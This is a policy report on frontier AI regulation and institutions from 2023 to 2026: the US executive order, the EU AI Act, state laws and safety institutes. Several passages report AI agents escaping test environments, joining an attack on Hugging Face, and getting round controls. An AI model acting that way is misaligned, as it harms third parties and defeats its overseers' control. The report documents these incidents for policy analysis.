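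Kamala Harris, the American vice-president, spoke at the US embassy in London on 1 November, the day the summit opened and two days after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. She did not cite either warning. She said AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons "could endanger the very existence of humanity", and argued that an older man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm also faces an existential threat. She announced several decisions, including an American AI safety institute and draft rules for the government's own use of AI. Her call for action on both present harms and extinction was close to what Emily Bender and other critics had wanted from the signatories in May.

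## Binding law: the US executive order and the EU AI Act

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before Harris spoke in London. It required the companies building the largest AI models to report their work to the government. A president can issue an executive order alone and the next president can cancel it, and Donald Trump cancelled this one when he returned to office in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024. It allows officials to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or to take the model off the European market. The Act is harder to change, because that takes a vote in the European Parliament and the agreement of most member states.

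### What the order made companies report

An executive order is an instruction to federal agencies. It can impose a duty on a private company only if a law passed by Congress allows it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War, to let presidents secure supplies for national defence. The Act also lets the president demand reports and records to study whether American industry could support the armed forces. Earlier presidents had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security sends companies compulsory surveys about their staff, suppliers and finances. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars or a year in prison. Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to use this power on AI companies.

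The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health (Federal Register, 2023). It gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws in a wide range of targets, and escaping human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is the fear behind the extinction statement. A model was covered even if safeguards stopped ordinary users from reaching these abilities.

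A company can't easily apply that definition in advance, because it learns what a model can do only by testing it. Biden therefore added a compute threshold, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had fast enough connections and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

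The developer of a covered model had to report on three subjects:

- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done in response.

Companies had to include in their reports any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication, until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on such tests.

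This part of the order required companies to report test results but did not require them to run tests, although the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, described it as imposing both. A company that had not tested its model for biological weapons risks had no results to hand over, and officials could not stop a release because the results were bad. The licence that Altman had proposed to the Senate in May would have required testing and allowed officials to block a release.

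### The survey and the unfinished rule

Commerce secretary Gina Raimondo discussed the plan at Stanford on 26 January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). That day, her department sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. By October, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), companies had reported their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the computing clusters they owned. The government must keep the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether they are complete.

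The order required reports "on an ongoing basis", which one survey could not provide. On 11 September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large cluster, or if it planned to do either in the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

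The bureau thought that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds, all of them rich. It estimated that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months of one employee's time at each company if there were 15. It also conceded that the 10^26 threshold was higher than the amount of computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". In 2024, the government could therefore learn more from the reports on clusters and future training runs than from those on finished models.

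Because its authority came from a defence law, the bureau had to justify the rule on military grounds. It argued that makers of missiles, radar and cybersecurity software would soon depend on these models, so the government had to know which companies could supply them and whether the models were reliable and secure. It also argued that the government had to prepare for enemies who might use the models to make weapons. Some of this is convincing, but a test for self-replication seems out of place in a study of industrial capacity.

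Opponents attacked both the legal basis and the policy. Some Republicans in Congress called it a flawed use of the Defense Production Act, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Defense Production Act plainly lets the government collect information for a study of industry, but it is less clear that quarterly reports with no end date count as a study, and no court has decided the question. The investor Marc Andreessen objected that America was holding itself back while China raced ahead. The Biden administration left office without publishing a final rule, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI tug-of-war*.

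### What ended on 20 January 2025

Trump revoked the order within hours of his inauguration. The Associated Press, in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), described the reporting duty as in effect until that day, whereas ARI called the requirements theoretical because the rule was never final. The two accounts are compatible because the companies had a legal duty to answer the January 2024 survey, but no regulation yet required them to report again. Counted from the survey, America's one binding measure for frontier models lasted 360 days. About four weeks after the revocation, Musk's xAI released Grok 3, one of the first models that outside estimates put clearly above 10^26 operations.

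Most of the order's other work was finished by then. The White House claimed in October 2024 that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions, all on schedule. Several dealt with extreme risks. The Department of Energy had built tools to test whether models could help with nuclear weapons, and NIST had published guidance on managing the risks of dual-use models. The White House science office had written a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and planned to make recipients of federal research money buy only from suppliers that followed it. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework.

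Much of the rest of the list has little to do with catastrophe. Agencies wrote guidance on AI in schools, housing and hiring, recruited more than 250 AI specialists and gave over 150 research teams access to computing power. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, told the Associated Press that the order's work was done "whether or not it's rescinded". That holds for the reports and guidelines, which anyone can still read, but not for the duty on companies, the only part of the order that could bind a frontier developer.

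Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a second order, Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI. The proposed reporting rule was frozen, along with another that would have required cloud-computing firms to identify foreign customers and report when they trained large models. The second rule resembled the customer checks that the Future of Life Institute had proposed in April 2023. The American AI safety institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had founded it under older powers. The department still has general authority to survey industries, so a later administration could send AI companies another questionnaire without a new law.

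In its last week, the Biden administration issued an export rule on advanced chips that also restricted the export of model weights for the first time. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the restriction, like Biden's order, applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The department told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

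Trump returned to the subject in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme. Companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Intelligence and security agencies decide which models the order covers by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the scheme has a gap if a major developer declines to take part. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so the administration was willing to compel a company in a single case without writing a general rule.

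### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the closest any American legislature came to licensing frontier models during the two-year window. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that published the extinction statement, was a co-sponsor. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or certain kinds of damage totalling at least $500 million. Outside auditors would have checked its compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued it. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI,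 Google and Meta opposed it. Both chambers passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a rule based on size would give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous.

Two states have since passed laws on frontier AI. Newsom signed Wiener's narrower Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. Since January 2026, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations have had to publish safety information, and those with revenue over 500 million dollars a year must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can seek up to a million dollars for each violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature passed it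 in June 2025, two weeks after the window closed, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, to take effect in January 2027. Both laws require transparency, whereas Senate Bill 1047 would have forbidden a dangerous release. In the same month that Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Trump signed an order that "seeks to counter the state-level AI regulatory landscape" (WilmerHale, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026), but an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute.

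### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 classified AI by its use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and allowed high-risk uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring, if the supplier met requirements on data, accuracy, documentation and human oversight. It also gave people the right to know that they were talking to a machine. The proposal set no specific requirements for general-purpose language models. If somebody turned one into a tool for screening job applicants, the duties fell on the company that sold the tool. Hirono raised the same problem with IBM's proposal at the Senate hearing in May 2023.

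The member states tried to fill this gap in their common position of 6 December 2022. They had been negotiating for more than a year, so the release of ChatGPT six days earlier cannot explain the text. Their position defined a "general purpose AI system" as one whose provider intended it for generally applicable functions, such as recognising speech or answering questions. If such a system could serve a high-risk use, its provider would have to meet the high-risk requirements, in a form that the Commission would work out within 18 months. A provider was exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions in good faith. The text had no compute threshold and no category for the most capable models.

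EU work on regulating general-purpose AI had therefore already begun by 22 March 2023, the date on the pause letter. About a week earlier, the Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, had circulated draft duties for such systems. The Parliament's committees voted on a more developed version on 11 May, and the full chamber approved it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28.

The Parliament's version regulated "foundation models" themselves, whatever they were used for. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts, and document the risks they could not remove. The models would also need appropriate levels of, among other things, interpretability and "corrigibility", a term from alignment research for whether people can correct or stop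 a system. The rules would apply to every foundation model, however small, and their list of risks did not mention weapons or loss of control.

The three institutions then had to agree on one text. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising AI company to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after three days of talks. It placed fairly light duties on all providers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on providers of the most capable models, which it classed as having "systemic risk". None of the three institutions' earlier positions had included this class or the compute threshold that defines it. These are the parts of the Act that the 2023 warnings could most plausibly have influenced, though Biden's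 order had also used a compute threshold six weeks earlier.

The extreme risks entered the law at the same time. The definition of systemic risk covers serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread through the many products built on a model. One of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, lists more specific risks, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves or train other models, and loss of control over models that are not aligned with human intent. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties.

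The Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The first bans took effect in February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, two months after the window closed, so by a strict reading the Act was adopted inside the window but did not bind frontier developers until after it. The Commission's powers to enforce those duties began a year later.

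### The rules for models with systemic risk

Providers of general-purpose models in the EU have to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk have additional duties, even if they release the model openly for free. Other open models are exempt from some of the paperwork.

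The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs to its systemic-risk class if training took more than 10^25 operations in total, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, which would place it above the European threshold and well below the American one. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company should estimate the computation before it begins a large training run. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold into the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as how autonomous the model is, what tools it can use and how many people use it. The Commission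 can change the threshold without a new law.

The EU AI Act requires the provider to test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, and to record the results. It does not list the tests, partly because the science of testing was still immature, as Amodei had told the Senate.

**Risk assessment and mitigation.** The company then has to identify the systemic risks, find their sources and reduce them. The Act sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. It also does not require permission before release, so it is closer to a duty of care than to the approval of medicines, which Marcus used as his model.

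If something goes seriously wrong, the provider must document and report it without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models. The report must include possible corrective measures.

The provider must protect the model and the physical equipment it runs on against cyberattack. Anyone with a stolen copy of the weights could use the model without the provider's safeguards.

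The Commission can ask a company for documents, evaluate the model if they are insufficient, and order the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. For an intentional or negligent breach, it can fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The fixed sum is higher for companies with a turnover below 500 million euros, so a small developer risks a larger share of its turnover than a large one.

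### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves words such as "state of the art" undefined, so it can be unclear what would satisfy them. To address this, independent experts wrote a Code of Practice after consulting companies, academics and campaigners. Bengio, who had signed both warnings, led the group on technical measures against systemic risk. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the deadline in the Act and about three weeks before the duties began. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only companies with models in the systemic-risk class need the safety and security chapter.

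A company that signs the safety chapter promises to write a framework for managing risk and send the AI Office a report on each model before releasing it. It must examine four dangers for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The company itself decides beforehand how much risk to accept, and may go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay", from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

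Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act either way. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while companies that refuse must show it another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Meta declined, saying that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Companies that signed in 2025 could not be fined under the Act for another year.

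### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the grace period that Stan (2026) declared over in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* had ended only for newer models.

The AI Office sent its first formal questions later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Mondaq reports that the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release, and separately questioned more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the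 office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) also reports over 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but says their answers were about safety. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and if it is right, most of the first letters were about copyright.

Accidents during development were a harder test for the Act. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing two of its models, more than 700 agents (copies of a model that act on their own) joined in an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic reported similar incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply in such cases, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research and testing before they reach the market. A Commission official disagreed in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the office would not apply the rules to testing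 itself, but that they would apply once a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

The Commission's reading is sensible as policy, since an escape during testing is the kind of event the warnings described. It is weaker as a reading of the text, because a company doesn't obviously place a model on the market by losing control of it. The company's position is harder to defend if it signed the Code of Practice, which covers risks throughout a model's life, including its development. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the Commission's first legal clashes with the companies. The article's headline refers to an investigation, but the AI Office had only sent requests for information.

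On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters in Lisbon that the office wanted to know how many there had been, which models were involved and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the companies had filed reports, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. If she is right, fines can't ensure that every incident is reported, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

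Virkkunen also said the AI Act requires outside experts to test very capable models. The Act's text requires only evaluation, and the firmer commitment to outside testers is in the voluntary code. The difference would matter if the Commission tried to fine a company that had not signed the code.

She said investigations were possible, but requests for information always came first. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, now covers the law in a newsletter. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. By early December, the Commission had announced no fine and no order to withdraw a general-purpose model.

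The newest part of the Act, which took effect on 2 December, bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 35 million euros or 7 per cent of turnover. That is more than twice the maximum for a developer that fails to assess whether its model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

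### One model under both laws

Under Biden's order, an American company that trained a language model with 5 × 10^25 operations would not have had to report the model, its weights or its test results, because that was half the reporting threshold. This would have been true even if tests had shown that the model could help with weapons, because only the amount of computation counted until the Commerce Department wrote new criteria. If the company had trained the model mainly on DNA sequences, however, it would have had to report it, because the computation would have been 500 times the lower threshold for such models.

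The company probably would not have had to report under the cluster rule either. A cluster of reportable size, running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, would finish the training in just under six days, but few developers work that fast. Spread over 90 days, the training needs an average of about 6.4 × 10^18 operations a second. If the chips reach a third of their theoretical speed, a cluster with a maximum of about 1.9 × 10^19 would be enough, which is less than a fifth of the reportable size. The company would have had to report only if it owned a cluster of reportable size or planned a training run at least twice as big.

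The same model is at five times the EU threshold. If the company intends to sell it there in 2026, it should work out the total compute before training starts and notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will pass 10^25 operations. It may claim an exception, but until the Commission agrees, it has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the company risks up to 60 million if its turnover is 2 billion and up to 15 million if its turnover is 200 million.

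The US order would have been stricter in one respect. It would have required an American company to report its plans for training a large enough model, even if the company never meant to sell it. The EU's duties depend on bringing the model to the European market, so they put much less constraint on a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own use.

The model would also have been below the 10^26 threshold in California's vetoed bill, and it is below the same threshold in the state laws that followed. A developer in 2026 can build a far more capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations than OpenAI could when it trained GPT-4 with perhaps 2 × 10^25. Altman told Ossoff in 2023 that any such threshold would have to fall as methods improved, but the American thresholds have stayed at 10^26.

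## New institutions and public money

Britain passed no law on frontier models in the two-year period, but it promised about four times as much public money as the United States for a body to test them. When ministers first announced that body, its main purpose was to help Britain build its own AI.

### Britain's taskforce and the institute that replaced it

The plan for a taskforce on foundation models first appeared in the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), a paper on defence and foreign policy that the foreign secretary presented to Parliament on 13 March 2023. That was nine days before the date on the pause letter and one day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The government's motive at that stage was competition. Tech Monitor quoted Adrian Joseph, the chief data and AI officer of the telecoms company BT, who had told MPs that Britain was in an "AI arms race". He thought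 the country should invest in its own large language models or risk losing out to the big technology companies and possibly China.

On 24 April, a month after the letter, the UK government gave the Foundation Model Taskforce an initial £100 million to spend on computing infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The taskforce would report directly to the prime minister. Ministers also hoped that Britain would become a "global standard bearer for AI safety", but neither stated use of the money was safety research.

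On 18 June Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair of the taskforce. In April he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling on companies to slow down "the race to God-like AI". He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023). Over the summer the taskforce shifted to testing other developers' models for dangerous abilities and recruited researchers to do it. In September it took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. On 2 November, at the Bletchley Park summit, Sunak turned it into the AI Safety Institute. He promised to keep its funding at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money.

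The taskforce was already under way when the pause letter came out, but the £100 million and the focus on safety both came later. The warnings therefore can't explain why Britain had a taskforce, though they might explain what it did with the money.

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, reported that it would set up a new team on criminal misuse. The title overstates the change, which was mainly the addition of work on crime. Testing models for help with biological weapons before release is prevention, and the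 institute had already done it under its old name.

The institute has grown a good deal since then. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran it until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and moved the institute into his own office. In its last accounts, DSIT (2026) reported that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. In several tests, the institute found ways to get a model to help with biological weapons, and the developer fixed these weaknesses before release. The institute also offers Inspect, a free program for running safety tests, and in December 2025 it published a report on trends across the models it had tested. The report found that AI systems now helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously beyond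 them, which is close to what Dario Amodei predicted to the Senate in 2023.

The AI Security Institute lists Hogarth as its chair and Yoshua Bengio as a member of its advisory board. Its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute has no legal powers, so it cannot demand a model, stop a release or fine anyone. It gets early access to models only because the companies agree to provide it.

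The government planned to spend £240 million on the institute over the four years from April 2026, or £60 million a year. On 24 October 2026 the chancellor added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If that covers the same four years, the institute will have £90 million a year. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the increase to that year's security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) puts the whole AI security package in that Budget at more than £415 million. techUK represents technology companies and had asked for more money for the institute. Those companies have reason to support the institute, because it brings expertise to testing their products and cannot block them.

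The same package included £165 million for work on biological threats, £100 million of it for a new laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The credits could nominally triple the laboratory's resources, but it will then depend on two companies whose products are among the possible sources of the threat.

The government also kept its aim of building British AI, pursuing it through a separate body. In November 2025 DSIT set up a Sovereign AI Unit to back British firms with up to £500 million, about twice what the government then planned to give the institute over four years.

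### The American centre

Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, one day before Sunak launched the British one. The Commerce Department placed it in NIST, which writes standards but does not regulate. At first the institute had no budget and no law establishing it. In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on setting it up. That summer the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal computer systems, added another $10 million.

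In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Before the end of the year, it and its British counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The agreements were voluntary. Biden's executive order required companies to report their own tests to the Commerce Department, but not to let the institute run any. In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the order, the institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, to write new tests.

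The Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025, four days after the two-year window closed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said. It is hard to see which limits he meant, because the institute had never had the power to impose any. The centre kept much of the old work, including voluntary tests of commercial models and guidelines on security. Its stated priorities changed more. NIST (2026) lists five:

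- spreading AI through the American economy;
- making other countries more receptive to American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- helping companies to deploy American AI securely;
- protecting it from adversaries.

Loss of control, which the signatories of the extinction statement feared, would have to fit under secure deployment.

Money remained scarce. In its 2026 budget request, NIST (2025) asked Congress for 707 million dollars for its research account, which would have cut that account's programmes by about 150 million. Congress refused most of the cut. It also set aside at least 55 million for NIST's work on AI, including "up to $10,000,000" for the centre, according to the text quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. NIST could legally spend less than that on the centre. In the same act, members of Congress directed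 663 million dollars of NIST's budget, about 66 times the centre's maximum, to particular projects, many of them construction work at outside institutions.

IFP, a Washington think tank that wants the centre to grow, put the cost of one technical employee at about 350,000 dollars a year, including overheads. At that rate 10 million dollars would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing. With part of the loan from the modernisation fund, the centre had about 15 million for 2026. IFP estimated that a minimal version needed 26 million and that one able to carry out everything in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 needed 84 million. It also calculated that the United States would have to spend 850 million a year to match the share of its government budget that Britain spends on its institute. The British institute's actual budget is a better comparison, because testing a model costs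 about the same whatever the size of the country. That budget is £60 million, or about 80 million dollars, close to the 84 million IFP proposed.

The Trump administration has since asked Congress to raise the centre's budget from 11 million to 28 million dollars for 2027, while cutting NIST's laboratories as a whole by 115 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two of the agency's officials. IFP gives the request as 27 million. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget when the officials presented these figures in June 2026. That month the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre in law and authorise money for it, though later spending bills would have to provide that money, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).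 Until a bill of this kind passes, a commerce secretary can rename, move or close the centre without asking Congress.

In April 2026 officials hired a director for what is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. The centre took its current name in the autumn, after Trump had ordered his officials to say "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. In October Reuters relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

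AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* described the change in November as informal and gave the arguments on both sides. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence and perhaps money. Britain's institute also moved closer to the head of government in 2026, so the move alone doesn't prove much. The more worrying sign is that the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular models, and members of Congress were asking why as early as August. OpenAI had meanwhile asked for more money and support for the centre.

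The centre remains active. In October 2026 Scale AI published the first test to come out of the 2025 agreement, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the company tried it on about 30 frontier models. The best model answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, and most models answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. The centre and two federal security agencies also wrote ten voluntary practices for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they deal with AI agents that act without instruction and get round the controls on them. The practices call for developers to watch for unexpected behaviour, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents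 before the agents resume work, and notify the government. The document is modest, but it addresses loss of control more directly than anything else the centre has issued since its name changed in 2025.

The centre also has a part in the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. The White House finished the framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that it had not been published. Outsiders therefore can't tell what access the centre gets, or when. The British institute plainly still does the work it was founded to do. The American centre still tests models, but it has no permanent director, publishes fewer results and has much the same money as in 2024.

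### The EU, Canada, Japan and the network

The European Commission created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024, before the Parliament's final vote on the AI Act. The office opened that summer inside the Commission's department for digital policy, and many of its first officials had already worked on AI there. The Commission planned for about 140 staff in five units. Only one unit deals with the safety of the most capable models. Others write and apply rules, support research and robotics, or promote the use of AI, so the total is a poor guide to how many people work on extreme risks. The office's costs are part of the Commission's own budget, so they are hard to compare with the British or American sums.

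The EU's AI Office has far greater enforcement powers under the AI Act than any AI safety institute, but it has less access to models before release than the British institute. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice send the Office a report on each new model, whereas the British institute gets hands-on access by agreement.

In its April 2024 budget, Canada promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for an AI safety institute, which opened that November. The institute funds research through the National Research Council and CIFAR, a research charity, but cannot regulate. A bill that would have created a Canadian AI regulator lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, suspended Parliament. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside a government agency for information technology, with a staff of a few dozen at most. It writes voluntary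 guides for companies on how to evaluate models and try to make them misbehave. Singapore gave the title of AI safety institute to a research centre it had founded in 2022 with 50 million Singapore dollars.

Governments agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to link these bodies in a network, which first met in San Francisco that November. Its members have tested models together to check whether their methods give the same results. That is useful because a developer could otherwise choose whichever laboratory gave its model the best results. The network has almost no staff of its own and no authority over anyone. In December 2025 the members dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes for one that refers to measurement, evaluation and science. The British and American bodies had removed the word "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

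### Grants for safety research

In April 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for much more public funding for technical safety research. Governments opened several programmes during this period, though earlier decisions had funded two of the largest.

The US National Science Foundation announced its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, a month before the pause letter. It offered 20 million dollars for research on how to guarantee that machine learning systems behave safely, with part of the money coming from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The foundation awarded the first 10.9 million in the autumn of 2023. The programme predated the extinction statement, although its first awards came afterwards.

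Before 2023, the British government had set aside £800 million for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious and risky projects. In 2024 ARIA decided to spend £59 million of this existing budget on Safeguarded AI, a programme that tries to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do.

The British institute opened two funds in the period covered here. At the Seoul summit it announced £8.5 million of Systemic Safety Grants for studying how society can withstand the effects of AI, with up to £4 million offered in the first round. In March 2025 DSIT (2025) opened applications to a Challenge Fund for researchers and nonprofits anywhere in the world. Turner's *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security* lists protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse among the fund's subjects. In San Francisco in 2024, governments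 and charities also promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, mainly to help people recognise faked images and sound, which has little to do with extreme risk. The British institute's first fund devoted to alignment, initially £15 million, came in July 2025, two months after the period ended.

### What the money adds up to

The table lists the sums that governments promised between 22 March 2023 and 30 May 2025 for testing advanced AI or researching its safety. It also includes the American programme announced a month before that period began. The dollar column uses average exchange rates for the period, 1.27 US dollars to the pound and 0.73 to the Canadian dollar. A dash in the spending column means there is no comparable figure.

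| Body or programme | Announced | Appropriated or allocated | Spent or awarded | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
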